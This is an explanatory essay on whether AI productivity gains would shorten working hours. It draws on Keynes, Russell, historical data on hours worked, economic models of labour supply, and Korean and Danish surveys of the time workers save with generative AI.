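# Whether AI Productivity Gains Would Bring More Leisure, and What Stands in the Way

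## The promise of more free time and the conditions it depends on

Productivity is output per hour worked. When it rises, people can produce the same goods and services in less time. The hours saved can become free time, but they can also lead to more output, higher profits or unemployment. The hope that they will become free time is about a century old, and artificial intelligence has revived it. Jamie Dimon, head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, and Bill Gates, co-founder of Microsoft, have said that AI could bring a working week of two or three days. Schawbel (2026), who has spent several years studying the four-day week, reports and rejects these forecasts in *AI will not give you Fridays off*.

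### Keynes and Russell

The British economist John Maynard Keynes made the best-known case for the idea in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He argued that the world depression was obscuring a long upward trend. Capital growing at 2% a year would multiply about seven and a half times in a century, and technical efficiency was improving by more than 1% a year. He predicted that in a hundred years the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high. He thought the struggle for subsistence could be over, or nearly over, by about 2030 if the world avoided major wars and a large rise in population.

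Keynes expected job losses along the way, because people would find ways to save labour faster than they found new uses for it. He called this "technological unemployment", a term then new to many readers, and thought it would be temporary.

Keynes introduced the fifteen-hour week late in the essay, more as a remedy than as a forecast, and did not derive the number from his growth figures. He believed that most people would need some work to be content long after they had stopped needing the money. He therefore wanted to spread the remaining work as widely as possible, and suggested that three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week might be enough for a long time.

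Keynes's optimism rested on a distinction between absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative needs, which matter only because satisfying them lifts a person above others. He thought growth could satisfy the absolute needs but conceded that the relative ones might be insatiable. Incomes have since risen at least as much as he expected, but the fifteen-hour week has not arrived. BI Norwegian Business School attributes this to the lasting pull of status, while Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* attributes it to the well-off taking most of the gains since the 1980s.

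Keynes also looked ahead to the free time with "dread", because he thought generations of striving had left ordinary people badly prepared to enjoy it. He pointed to the rich of his day, who already had all the leisure they wanted. He thought most of them had "failed disastrously" to make a good life out of it.

Keynes expected growth to bring long working hours to an end, but the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in his 1932 essay *In Praise of Idleness* that they were already unnecessary. He imagined a trade that makes as many pins as the world needs, with everyone working eight hours a day. An invention then lets the same men make twice as many pins, but pins are already so cheap that a lower price would hardly sell any more. In a sensible world, Russell wrote, everyone in the trade would go down to four hours. In the actual world, the men keep working eight, there are too many pins,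 some employers go bankrupt and half the men lose their jobs. The total amount of free time is the same either way, but in the second case half the men are idle while the other half are still overworked.

Russell used the First World War as evidence that a four-hour day could support a whole society. Huge numbers of people had left ordinary production for the armed forces and munitions factories, yet by his account unskilled workers on the Allied side had lived better than before or since. He concluded that four hours' work a day should entitle a person to the necessities and basic comforts of life.

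The pin example depends heavily on its assumption about demand. If halving the price more than doubled sales, pin makers would hire more workers. Buyers who spend less on pins can also spend more on other things, which creates work elsewhere. Russell makes this point about spending at the start of the same essay. A narrower version of his argument still holds. When output grows more slowly than productivity, total hours must fall, and a society has some choice over whether everyone works a little less or a few people stop working altogether.

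### The uses of a productivity gain

An accounting identity, true by definition, sets out the possibilities:

output per person = output per hour × hours per worker × share of people with jobs

In a 2015 note for the St. Louis Fed, Ana Maria Santacreu compared countries' output per person by splitting it into output per hour, hours per worker and the share of people with jobs. In 2013, Germany's figures were 85%, 82% and 111% of the American ones, which multiply to put German output per person at 77% of the American level. The average German worker worked 18% fewer hours than the average American worker, but a larger share of Germans had jobs, so hours per head of population were only about 9% lower.

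Economists at the Banque de France split the last term into the share of working-age people who have jobs and the share of the population of working age. Multiplying hours per worker by the first share gives hours per person, which measures how much the adult population works as a whole. Hours per person can fall while hours per worker rise if enough people lose their jobs.

Take a town of 100 working-age people who all have 40-hour jobs and produce one unit of output an hour. Productivity then doubles.

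| Use of the gain | People with jobs | Weekly hours per worker | Total hours | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gain | 100 | 40 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Twice the output | 100 | 40 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Half the hours | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Half the jobs | 50 | 40 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| A mix of output and time | 100 | 30 | 3,000 | 6,000 |

Keynes hoped for large gains in both income and free time. For output per person to rise eightfold while the working week fell from, say, 45 hours to 15, output per hour would have to rise 24-fold, or about 3.2% a year for a century. According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, output per hour grew by 1.8% a year in America between 1995 and 2024, and by 1.1% in the European Union and Japan.

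### Forty per cent unemployment or a three-day week

The economist Alex Tabarrok applied the same arithmetic to AI in *AI, Unemployment and Work* (2026), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He wrote that a 40% unemployment rate and a three-day week are, to a first approximation, the same thing, though the first sounds catastrophic and the second wonderful. In the town of 100 people, the total is 2,400 hours a week whether 60 people work 40 hours each or all 100 work 24.

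Life in the two towns is very different. Suppose work pays $30 an hour in both, so total weekly earnings are $72,000 in each. In the first town, 60 people earn $1,200 each and have 128 hours a week away from work, including sleep. The other 40 earn nothing and have all 168 hours free. In the second town, everyone earns $720 and has 144 hours away from work.

Even in the second town, a full-time worker at that wage has lost 40% of her pay. To earn the old $1,200 in 24 hours, she needs $50 an hour, a rise of two-thirds. A rise of that size is plausible, because American output per hour grew 66% between 1995 and 2024, from $50.80 to $84.10 in constant prices, according to the OECD. In principle, Americans could by now have had a three-day week with roughly the same output per worker as in 1995. They took almost all of the gain as output instead. *Unit 3 Doing the best you can*, a chapter of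 CORE Econ's free economics textbook, describes American hours as little changed since 1960.

Tabarrok concludes that the difference between catastrophe and wonderland "boils down to distribution", and that governments have more control over how a country shares out its work than over how AI changes the total amount of work. He proposes declaring an "AI dividend" in the form of extra public holidays. In an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *You’re looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*, Tabarrok also named longer retirement and a longer childhood as ways of working less.

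The economist Dean Baker makes a similar argument from the left, though he doubts that AI will bring a productivity boom as large as Gates expects. Baker (2026) writes in *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang* that even a massive boom need not destroy jobs on a massive scale, because countries can shorten the working week and the working year. In *The GOP Wants to Put Workers Under AI's Thumb*, he offers what he calls a crude approximation, that 20% fewer hours per worker means 20% more jobs. (If total hours stayed the same, the figure would be 25%.) Rich countries already differ by this much. In 2022, workers averaged 1,811 hours in the United States, 1,511 in France and 1,341 in Germany, according to the Conversable Economist (2023), an economics blog.

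The accuracy of the approximation depends on whether one person can take over another's hours. If AI took over most of translators' work but little of nurses' work, a shorter week for nurses would create vacancies that translators could not fill without years of training. Tabarrok accepts that AI may make some people unemployable, but he finds it more plausible that such a general technology will make many people more productive, including many with fewer skills.

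Employers may also prefer the table row where output doubles. Lichtenberg quotes Michael Manos, chief technology officer of the data company Dun & Bradstreet, who had cut eight hours of work to two and concluded that he could now get 20 hours' worth of work.

### What counts as leisure

Leisure here means time free of paid work, housework, care and job search that a person can afford to spend as they like. By that definition, the 40 people without jobs in Tabarrok's first town arguably have the least leisure, even though they have the most time outside paid work. Unemployed people spend part of the week looking for work, and lack of money limits what they can do with the rest.

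Housework is easy to overlook because it is unpaid. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), which covers 2025, Americans aged 15 and over averaged 5.2 hours a day of leisure and sports, half of it watching television. About four in five did household chores on a given day, and those who did spent two to three hours on them. Among adults living with children under 18, those without jobs did 3.1 hours of household activities a day and those with jobs did 1.7. Some of those without jobs presumably gave up paid work because they had so much to do at home, so the gap does not measure what happens to a parent who loses a job. It does mean that time without paid work often goes to unpaid work. CORE Econ reports that the economic historian Robert Fogel counted housework and commuting as work when he estimated lifetime leisure. He subtracted this work, along with sleeping,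 eating and hygiene, from the 24-hour day.

Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, use the term "on-the-job leisure" for the slack time a worker gains when she uses AI to finish the same tasks with less time and effort but stays at work. She benefits because her job is easier, but she cannot use the time to collect her children from school, and she loses it if her employer notices and gives her more to do.

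### How people choose between money and time

Two opposing effects determine whether people who become more productive want shorter hours. CORE Econ illustrates them with a student who has a 70-day summer break and a shop job at $90 a day. She plans to work 36 days, earn $3,240 and keep 34 days free. If somebody gives her $1,000, a free day still costs her $90 in lost pay, but she can afford more of them, so she takes about 39 free days. Economists call this tendency to work less when better off the income effect.

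Suppose instead that a superstore offers her $130 a day and nobody gives her anything. She is better off again, and that alone would lead her to take 41 or 42 free days. But each free day now costs her $130 in lost pay. The substitution effect is the tendency to work more when the wage rises because free time has become more expensive, and in her case it outweighs the effect of being better off. She takes only 30 free days, works 40 and earns $5,200.

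Other preferences give the opposite answer. Let *t* be her free days, *c* her consumption, *w* the daily wage and *I* any income that does not come from work, so that *c* = *w*(70 − *t*) + *I*. If she ranks her options by *t* × (*c* − 200), so that only consumption above $200 counts for anything, her best choice is

*t* = 35 + (*I* − 200) / 2*w*

A higher wage now gives her more free days if she has no unearned income, but fewer if her unearned income is above $200. We therefore cannot tell from theory alone whether higher pay will shorten the working week. CORE Econ interprets the historical record as showing that the substitution effect was larger in Britain before 1870 and the income effect was larger in the twentieth century.

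In the formula, extra unearned income always means more free days, whatever the wage. AI's gains could reach people as higher wages or as unearned income. A pay rise encourages people to take more time off because they are richer, but also to take less because each day off costs them more in lost pay. A dividend or a universal basic income (a regular cash payment to every person, whether or not they work) has only the income effect, because it does not raise the pay lost by taking a day off.

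Workers may also receive none of the gain. The labour share is the part of national output paid to workers as wages and benefits, and the rest goes to the owners of capital. Average hourly pay equals output per hour times the labour share. Suppose output per hour doubles. If the labour share stays constant, hourly pay doubles too, and a worker with a 40-hour week can cut her hours to 20 without losing income. If the labour share falls from 60% to 45%, her hourly pay rises by only half, and she has to work almost 27 hours for the same income. If it falls to 30%, her hourly pay stays the same, and she still has to work 40 hours.

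### What has to hold

Productivity gains can lead to more leisure only if they first reach people as income, since a worker whose hourly pay stays the same loses income by working less. People then have to prefer free time to the extra goods they could have bought. Russell thought a rational socialist government would hold a popular vote on that choice each time output grew.

Workers also have to be able to get the shorter hours they want. CORE Econ points out that employees ordinarily cannot set their own hours, though they can look for another job or vote for a legal limit. Baker would start by changing the American law that makes employers pay a 50% premium for hours above 40 a week. He would apply the premium above 34 or 36 hours and raise it to 75%.

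None of this helps people whom AI leaves with no job to shorten. They need an income from some source other than wages.

Essentials must also stay affordable. A worker whose pay doubles from $30 to $60 an hour can cut her week from 40 hours to 20 and still earn $1,200. But if her weekly rent also doubles, from $400 to $800, she must work 26 hours and 40 minutes to keep the rest of her spending the same, and she loses a third of the free time she gained.

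Finally, people have to be able to use the time. Spence (2026), in *The Future of Leisure*, argues that free time becomes leisure only when something gives it structure, income and status. Russell granted that a man who has worked long hours all his life will be bored if he suddenly becomes idle, and he saw education as the remedy. Keynes advised people to start practising for leisure early.

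## How rising productivity has changed working hours since 1870

Workers in the countries that industrialised first now work about half as many hours a year as workers did in 1870. *The times they are not changin'* (Huberman and Minns, 2007) compiles annual hours per worker for eleven European countries, the United States, Canada and Australia.

| Annual hours per worker | 1870 | 1913 | 1929 | 1950 | 1980 | 2000 |
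|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,096 | 2,900 | 2,316 | 2,008 | 1,853 | 1,878 |
| United Kingdom | 2,755 | 2,656 | 2,257 | 2,112 | 1,758 | 1,653 |
| Germany | 3,284 | 2,723 | 2,128 | 2,372 | 1,696 | 1,463 |
| France | 3,168 | 2,933 | 2,198 | 2,045 | 1,696 | 1,443 |
| Average of 14 countries | 3,131 | 2,750 | 2,230 | 2,132 | 1,759 | 1,627 |

The decline was uneven. The average fell by 520 hours in the sixteen years from 1913 to 1929, slightly more than in the fifty years from 1950 to 2000. Huberman and Minns attribute the sudden drop to political and social pressure after the First World War, when the new International Labour Organization urged countries to adopt an eight-hour day. American hours stopped falling around 1980, while French and German hours kept falling.

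According to Our World in Data, the typical American already worked eight hours a day, five days a week by 1940, and most later reductions in working time came from holidays, leave and earlier retirement. Between 1870 and 2000, vacations and public holidays rose from 4 days a year to 20 in the United States and from 13 to 42.5 in Germany. Huberman and Minns estimate that Germany's extra days off accounted for almost half of the difference between German and American working time in 2000. They trace the gap in working time between Europe and America back to the nineteenth century and link it to faster wage growth, stronger labour movements and lower inequality in Europe.

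The table somewhat exaggerates the fall in working hours. Its figures up to 1929 cover full-time production workers outside farming, while those from 1950 cover everyone with a job, including part-timers. In *A Century of Work and Leisure*, Ramey and Francis (2009) included American farm and government workers from the start, who made up 40% of the workforce in 1900 and worked shorter weeks on average than factory workers. On this broader measure, the average American worker's week fell from 53 hours in 1900 to just under 38 in 2005. The 1900 figure in Huberman and Minns's series is 59 hours.

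### Hours per worker and hours per person

Hours per worker can fall while the population as a whole works as much as before. Boppart and Krusell (2016), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, therefore looked at total hours divided by population. In a panel of 25 countries, mostly in Europe and the Americas, hours per person fell by 0.46% a year between 1870 and 1998, enough to halve them in 150 years. The earliest figures are extrapolations for every country except Britain, but the decline also appears in the later data, at 0.40% a year between 1950 and 1998.

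The postwar United States is an exception. Between 1950 and 2013, American hours per person of working age showed no significant trend. Hours per worker continued to fall, but a growing share of the population took jobs, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. The pattern in Canada was similar.

Most of the new workers were women, and men took over some of the housework. Ramey and Francis estimated average weekly hours for Americans aged 25 to 54, including those without jobs:

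| Hours a week, ages 25–54 | Men, 1900 | Men, 2005 | Women, 1900 | Women, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 49.4 | 36.8 | 7.9 | 26.1 |
| Housework and care | 3.7 | 17.3 | 50.4 | 31.1 |
| Both together | 53.1 | 54.1 | 58.3 | 57.2 |

American output per hour rose about ninefold over the course of a century, but the total work of men and women in this age group changed by only about an hour a week. The way they divided that work between them changed greatly.

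### How much of the saved time became leisure

Ramey and Francis measured leisure by subtracting 77 hours for sleep, meals and washing from the 168 hours in a week, then subtracting paid work, school, housework, care and an allowance for commuting. By this measure, leisure for Americans aged 14 and over rose from 36.9 hours a week in 1900 to 40.6 in 2005. Paid work fell by 4.7 hours over the same period, but schooling rose by nearly two.

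The gain in leisure went mostly to the old and the young. People over 65 had about 14 more hours of leisure a week than in 1900, and those aged 14 to 17 had about five more. For people aged 25 to 54, leisure rose from 32.5 hours a week in 1900 to 37.1 in 1980, then fell to 32.2.

The early estimates of leisure are uncertain because few people kept time diaries before the 1920s. Under different assumptions, Ramey and Francis's estimate of weekly leisure in 1900 could be three hours lower or at least two hours higher, so the increase over the century could be anywhere from about two to about seven hours a week. In a 2006 draft of the same study, they found no increase.

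Aguiar and Hurst (2007) found in *Measuring Trends in Leisure* that between 1965 and 2003, leisure rose by six to nine hours a week for American men, as their paid work fell, and by four to eight hours for women, as their housework fell. They equated this to five to ten extra weeks of vacation a year.

Ramey and Francis found a smaller rise in leisure over the same years and gave three reasons for the difference. They counted child care as work at home, excluded workplace meals from working time in the early surveys, and took paid hours from the government's Current Population Survey. The treatment of child care matters most for whether people gained time to spend as they like. Feeding and dressing a child is not free time, so the smaller estimate is probably more accurate. The starting year also affects the result, since a study that begins in 1965 leaves out the decades when teenagers moved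 from work to school.

Both studies measure weekly leisure, but the gain looks much larger over a lifetime because people live longer and spend more years in retirement. According to Ramey and Francis, an American born in 2000 can expect about 143,000 hours of leisure after the age of 14, compared with 96,000 for one born in 1890. Almost all of the increase comes from longer lives, as leisure's share of the whole lifetime rose only from about 24% to 26%. Benjamin Hunnicutt's book *Free Time* argues that Americans forgot the goal of shorter hours. In a review of the book, Ramey (2013) replied that more free time was "a dream deferred until later in life".

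Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, made a similar calculation for British men. A 20-year-old in 1931 could expect to spend 38.5% of his remaining waking hours in paid work, and a 20-year-old in 2011 could expect to spend 22.8%. Expected time outside paid work rose by 58%, which Crafts thinks is more than Keynes would have predicted for a whole lifetime. Over two-thirds of the gain comes in retirement, when health may be failing, and some of it goes on housework. Leisure alone rose by 37% to 48%. Crafts also points out that people have to save for a long retirement, which gives them a reason to keep working full weeks while they are young.

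### A model of slowly falling hours

Economists had long based their standard growth models on the postwar American record. In those models, the income and substitution effects cancel exactly, so people work the same hours however rich they become. Boppart and Krusell asked what preferences would instead make hours fall slowly and steadily.

Suppose that productivity and the hourly wage both grow by a factor *g* each year, so that *g* is 1.02 when growth is 2%. Let hours change by the factor *g*⁻ᵛ, where *v* is a fixed number that describes people's preferences. Pay is the wage multiplied by hours, so income changes by *g* × *g*⁻ᵛ. If people spend a constant share of their income, consumption changes by the same factor:

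hours change by *g*⁻ᵛ

consumption changes by *g*¹⁻ᵛ

If *v* is zero, the income and substitution effects cancel, which is the standard case, so hours stay constant and people take the whole gain as goods. If *v* is above zero, the income effect is larger, and hours fall as wages rise. If *v* were 1, consumption would not grow, and people would take the whole gain as free time. A value slightly above zero therefore means that the income effect is only slightly larger and that most of the gain still goes into consumption.

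Boppart and Krusell proved that only one family of preferences gives constant growth in consumption together with a constant rate of decline in hours. With *h* for hours and *c* for consumption, a person's wellbeing must depend on

*c* × *f*(*h* × *c*ᵛᐟ⁽¹⁻ᵛ⁾)

where *f* is a function that falls as the quantity in brackets rises. When *v* is zero, the bracket contains only hours. When *v* is positive, consumption enters it too, so the same working week weighs more heavily on a richer person.

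Economists often use a special case that shows how the two effects combine. A person works until the pay for one more hour is worth no more to her than the effort. If the value she puts on an extra dollar is inversely proportional to *c*¹·⁵, and the burden of the last hour is proportional to her weekly hours, then *v* is 0.2.

Now her wage doubles. If she still worked 40 hours a week, her consumption would double too, and an extra dollar would be worth only 35% as much to her. Her last hour would earn twice as many dollars, so its pay would be worth 71% as much to her as before. The hour would be just as tiring, so she works less.

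She stops cutting her hours at about 35. Her consumption is then 74% higher than it was, an extra dollar is worth 44% as much to her as before, and an hour's pay is worth 87% as much. The burden of her last hour of work has also fallen to 87% of what it was, so the two are equal again.

Boppart and Krusell estimated *v* from rough long-run averages of 2% a year for productivity growth and 0.4% a year for the fall in hours. Solving 1.02⁻ᵛ = 0.996 gives a *v* of about 0.2. They also cite household-level estimates by Heathcote, Storesletten and Violante, which imply a value of 0.184.

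American data give a lower *v*. Between 1900 and 2005, by Ramey and Francis's estimates, productivity rose 9.2-fold while hours per person aged 14 and over fell from 27.7 a week to 23.0. With a *v* of 0.2, hours would have fallen to about 18. The actual fall corresponds to a *v* of 0.08. Hours per worker give a value of about 0.15, which is closer to 0.2. Boppart and Krusell designed their model for hours per worker and left out the decision whether to take a job at all.

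### What the trend implies for a fifteen-hour week

With a *v* of 0.2, cutting the working week from 40 hours to *H* requires productivity to grow by a factor of (40/*H*)⁵, where the exponent is 1/*v*. The productivity needed therefore rises steeply as the week gets shorter.

| Working week | Rise in productivity | Rise in consumption | Years at 2% growth | Years at 4% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
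| 35 hours | 2-fold | 1.7-fold | 35 | 18 |
| 32 hours | 3-fold | 2.4-fold | 56 | 28 |
| 24 hours | 13-fold | 8-fold | 129 | 65 |
| 15 hours | 135-fold | 51-fold | 248 | 125 |

On this trend, productivity would have to triple to bring a four-day week, and rise 13-fold to bring the three-day week that some business leaders expect from AI. Keynes's fifteen-hour week would come when people could consume about fifty times as much as today. Even if an AI boom doubled the growth rate, reaching that point would take more than a century.

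The rise in productivity needed to reach a fifteen-hour week depends heavily on the estimate of *v*. Boppart and Krusell put the long-run fall in hours at 0.3% to 0.5% a year. With productivity growing at 2% a year, those rates imply a *v* of about 0.15 to 0.25. Productivity would have to rise almost 700-fold at the lower value, but only about 50-fold at the higher one. The estimate matters much less for the effect of doubling productivity, which would cut the 40-hour week to 36 hours at the lower value and 34 at the higher.

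The calculation also assumes that wages rise as fast as productivity. If productivity doubles but hourly pay rises by only half, as in the earlier example of a falling labour share, a person who lives on her wages will want to work 37 hours, rather than the 35 she would choose if her pay doubled too. If her hourly pay does not rise at all, she has no reason in the model to cut her hours. The income that workers do not receive goes to owners of capital. They could use it to work less, but if they are few or already work little, average hours will hardly change.

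The model also applies only if people are free to choose their hours and their preferences stay the same. Boppart and Krusell leave out laws and other institutions because, they argue, these respond over a century to what people want. That is reasonable for the long-run average, but less so for a period like 1913 to 1929, when hours fell much faster than the trend. Institutions could also take decades to adjust to a sudden change in productivity. And *v* does not measure how people respond to unearned income, which experiments with cash payments test directly.

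Hours might also stop falling for good. Other economists attribute the historical decline to a minimum level of consumption that everyone must reach. Poor people work long hours to reach it, but once they are comfortably above it, further pay rises barely affect how much they work. The student in the earlier formula, who values only consumption above $200, behaves like this if she has no unearned income. She takes 25 free days out of 70 at a wage of $10 a day, 30 at $20 and 34 at $100, but never more than 35.

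Boppart and Krusell acknowledge this rival theory, which, unlike their own, implies that hours will stay flat whatever happens to productivity. They doubt that it can explain such a long, steady decline, but leave the question open. American hours have been flat since 1980, which is compatible with the rival theory, while the continued fall in French and German hours up to 2000 fits their own model better.

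### Why Keynes was wrong about hours

American productivity in 2005 was already 5.6 times its 1930 level, according to Ramey and Francis, but leisure had risen by only 3%. Keynes was wrong about how people would use the gain. He expected the income effect to outweigh the substitution effect by much more than it has. His prediction, taken as an eightfold rise in income and a fall in the working week from 45 hours to 15, implies a *v* (the percentage fall in hours for each 1% rise in productivity) of about 0.35, well above the long-run estimate of 0.2.

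Freeman notes in *Why Do We Work More than Keynes Expected?* that until late in the twentieth century most economists, like Keynes, thought the income effect, which leads people to work less as they grow richer, was stronger than the incentive to work more for higher pay. Freeman argues that they underestimated how strongly pay keeps even well-off people working. For example, higher wages for women drew many of them into jobs even as their husbands' incomes rose.

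#### The long hours of high earners

Harford (2015), in *The rewards for working hard are too big for Keynes's vision*, reports that the economists Gary Becker and Luis Rayo suggest the rich people Keynes knew may have misled him about how much people would work as they grew richer. A gentleman in 1920s London who lived on his investments could be as rich as a partner in a New York law firm today. The gentleman lost no income by spending the afternoon at his club, but the lawyer bills by the hour and loses a great deal by taking the afternoon off. The gentleman's wealth let him work less (the income effect) without increasing the pay he lost by taking time off (the substitution effect).

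Low-paid Americans used to work longer hours than the highly paid, but Freeman reports that the pattern reversed in the second half of the twentieth century. Aguiar and Hurst found that between 1985 and 2005 leisure rose by eight hours a week for men who had not finished high school and fell by six hours for men with college degrees. In Britain, Crafts found that highly educated men did less paid work than poorly educated men in the 1970s and slightly more by 2014.

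Long hours among highly paid people are awkward for Boppart and Krusell, because in their model people with higher wages should work less. They reply that a high wage may be temporary, so people work more while it lasts, that some jobs pay more per hour to people who work long hours, and that people who find effort easy may both earn more and work more. They also cite Heathcote and colleagues, who found that people with higher wages work slightly less after controlling for age and year. If they are right, highly paid people can work long hours even while a general rise in wages slowly shortens the workweek.

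#### Enjoyment of work

Some people work long hours because they like their jobs. In a 2016 interview with Government Executive, the economist Benjamin Friedman offered this as a reason why top earners do not cut back. Freeman adds that many people value the social contact they get at work, and that unemployment reduces reported happiness more than the loss of income alone would.

In a 1985 survey that Ramey and Francis cite, Americans rated their enjoyment of activities out of ten. Work scored 7, above housework at 5.8 and grocery shopping at 5.5, but below watching television at 7.8 and visiting friends at 8.2. These averages help explain why most people would not want to stop work altogether, which Keynes also believed, but not why people who can afford a 30-hour week work 40 hours. The extra hours take time from activities they enjoy more. Enjoyment of work is a more plausible explanation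 for the well-paid professionals Friedman had in mind, but the survey averages do not separate them from everyone else.

Work may also have become more pleasant. Ramey and Francis suspect that the average office worker today likes the job better than the average factory worker did in 1900. If so, people have had less reason to escape work as they grew richer, which could have hidden part of the income effect. They had no measurements to test the idea.

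#### Unequal gains

In *Labor's Paradise Lost*, Keynes's biographer Robert Skidelsky argues that many workers never became rich enough to choose shorter hours. Friedman holds a similar view. Boppart and Krusell list stagnant median wages as one possible reason for the American exception, since even in their model people whose wages do not grow have no reason to work less. The timing is consistent with this explanation, as American inequality began to widen in the late 1970s and hours per person rose during the following decade.

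Aguiar and Hurst found that the least educated men gained the most leisure, while men with degrees lost leisure even as their pay pulled ahead. If a lack of money were the main obstacle to leisure, the pattern should have been the reverse. Some of the extra leisure of less educated men may be time without a job, which they lack the money to enjoy. But stagnant wages cannot explain the loss of leisure among men with degrees.

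Freeman links inequality to hours in a different way, through promotion. Where pay is more unequal, a promotion brings a larger raise, so workers gain more from an extra hour that improves their chance of getting one. Bonuses and promotion contests strengthen this incentive, and computers make the extra hours easier to work. In 2004, some 10 million Americans did unpaid work at home on top of their jobs, averaging 6.8 hours a week.

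Freeman cites evidence that people work longer hours in more unequal countries and, within the United States, in occupations with more unequal pay. Huberman and Minns found a similar link between inequality and hours in the late nineteenth century. Unequal countries also tend to have weaker unions and lower taxes, so comparisons between countries cannot isolate the effect of unequal pay. The comparison between American occupations is more convincing because the workers live under the same national laws. This comparison and the long hours of the highly educated suggest that inequality has kept hours long more by raising the reward for extra work than by leaving people too poor to work less.

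#### New wants

Growth also brings new products that people come to want. Freeman lists cars, home computers, cheap flights and large advances in medicine among the things Keynes's grandchildren enjoy. People would probably have had enough sooner if they could only buy more of the goods on sale in 1930. Crafts mentions a related explanation, that advertising may have changed what people want.

The claim that new goods kept people working longer is hard to test, because nobody can observe how long they would have worked without those goods. Consumption has risen steadily since 1870, as it would if wants kept growing, but a strong substitution effect would also produce that rise. New wants explain differences between countries less well, since Germans can buy almost everything that Americans can but work several hundred fewer hours a year.

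#### Positional goods

The economist Fred Hirsch developed Keynes's point about relative needs in his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*, which introduced the term "positional good". A positional good is one that people value for how it compares with what others have, or one whose supply is fixed. People cannot all have more of it, even if they all get richer. A house by a lake is positional because lakeshore is limited, and a degree from a famous university is positional because employers use it to rank applicants.

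Suppose a town has 100 households and ten houses on the lake, which go to the ten highest bidders. Every household's hourly wage then doubles. If they all keep working 40 hours a week, they can all bid twice as much, so the price of the houses doubles and the same ten households live on the lake. If one of those ten halves its hours while the others keep working 40, it will have the same income as before but lose its house to a higher bidder. If all 100 households cut their hours to 20 together, the same ten would keep their houses at the old price and every household would have 20 more free hours a week.

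Robert Frank, another economist, has argued that people compare visible things such as houses and cars more than they compare free time. As a result, he argues, they spend too much of any gain on visible things, even when each person would prefer that everyone worked less. If he is right, people may work long hours to keep up with others, so long hours do not prove that they value goods more than time.

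The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. Huberman and Minns discuss Samuel Bowles and Yongjin Park's theory that people try to match the consumption of the rich, and so work longer hours as inequality rises. Hours and inequality are correlated in the data, but Freeman's promotion incentives would also produce that correlation. The link between hours and unequal pay within an occupation seems to favour Freeman, although people may also compare themselves with their colleagues, which could produce the same link.

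Annual hours per worker have nearly halved since 1870, though people presumably cared about status then too, so competition for status cannot fully explain working hours. It could still have slowed the decline, and it may matter more as people grow richer. When machines make ordinary goods cheap, households have more money left to bid for things that machines cannot make more of.

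## What generative AI has done to working time so far

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, workers have taken up generative AI (software that produces text, computer code or images on request) faster than any earlier technology. Many users report that it saves them time. Yet their recorded hours have barely changed, and Americans in the jobs best suited to AI have reported longer working days. These findings can be consistent, because a worker may finish her tasks sooner but still stay at her desk until five and send more prompts after dinner.

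### How much time users save

Suh and Oh, two economists at the Bank of Korea, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. Just over half had used generative AI for work at some point, and 37% had used it in the past week. Respondents reported the hours they spent at work and the hours they actually worked, excluding breaks and idle time. They then estimated how AI had changed the time each of their main tasks took.

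Among people who had used AI in the past week, active working time fell by an average of 3.8%, or 18 minutes in an eight-hour day. Across all workers, including non-users, the saving was 1.4%, or about 7 minutes a day. A user who could save up 18 minutes a day would have about eight and a half extra days off a year. To move to a four-day week without producing less, she would have to save 96 minutes a day.

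About half of the users saved almost no time, while a minority reported savings of more than 20%. Workers saved most on problem-solving and data analysis (11.8%) and on preparing educational materials (9.8%). Ten of the 156 tasks compared took longer with AI, mainly those that involve physical coordination or customer complaints. Workers with 20 more years of experience saved about two percentage points less. Suh and Oh put the saving at 2.8% for professionals and 1.9% for administrative staff, the groups that saved most. These figures are hard to reconcile with an average of 3.8% unless they include people who do not use AI.

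Danish workers gave a similar estimate. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed about 25,000 people at the end of 2024 in eleven occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including teaching, accounting and software development. Those who had ever used a chatbot at work saved 3.0% of their working hours on average, or 14 minutes a day. Marketing professionals saved 6.1% and teachers only 0.7%. The figures are rough because respondents chose between broad ranges, and the paper counted every answer of more than an hour a day as 90 minutes.

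Both surveys depend on people's own guesses about how long their work would have taken without AI. Humlum and Vestergaard cite experiments suggesting that workers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

### Where the saved minutes go

Suh and Oh also asked users how much they produced with AI, counting their output before AI as 100. Workers who saved a lot of time did not report larger gains in output than workers who saved little (the correlation was 0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that users took the gain mainly as on-the-job leisure, meaning slack during paid hours. Many salaried employees have a fixed amount of work to deliver, so they gain little by doing more.

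The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose AI raises two people's productivity by the same amount. One does her usual work in less time, so she reports a time saving and no change in output. The other uses the time saved to do more work, so she reports more output and no time saving. In a sample split evenly between these two types, reported time savings and output would not rise together, even though half the people had turned their whole gain into output. Guesswork would also pull the correlation towards zero, and some answers are surprising, since 36% of users reported that their output had fallen.

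Suh and Oh estimate slack more directly. Among users, on-the-job leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of time at work, or about 6 minutes in an eight-hour day. That is only about a third of the 18 minutes users reported saving. Suh and Oh do not account for the rest, and some of it may have gone into extra work after all. Users seem to value the slack. Those who saved more time reported a larger rise in job satisfaction, even after controlling for changes in output.

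By contrast, among Danish users who saved time, 85% told Humlum and Vestergaard that they spent some of it on other tasks, and 29% that they spent more time on the same tasks. Only 7% mentioned breaks and 6% leisure. These are percentages of respondents, who could give more than one answer, so they do not show how much of the saved time went to each use. Workers may also be reluctant to admit to idling in a survey from the national statistics office.

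Some of the other tasks exist only because of AI. About 8% of Danish users at workplaces with no AI initiatives had taken on new tasks, compared with about 17% at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, supplied them or trained staff to use them. Around a third of the new AI-related work is checking chatbot output or making sure people use chatbots properly. Some teachers who have never used a chatbot now spend time looking for homework their pupils wrote with one.

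### Recorded hours and pay in Denmark

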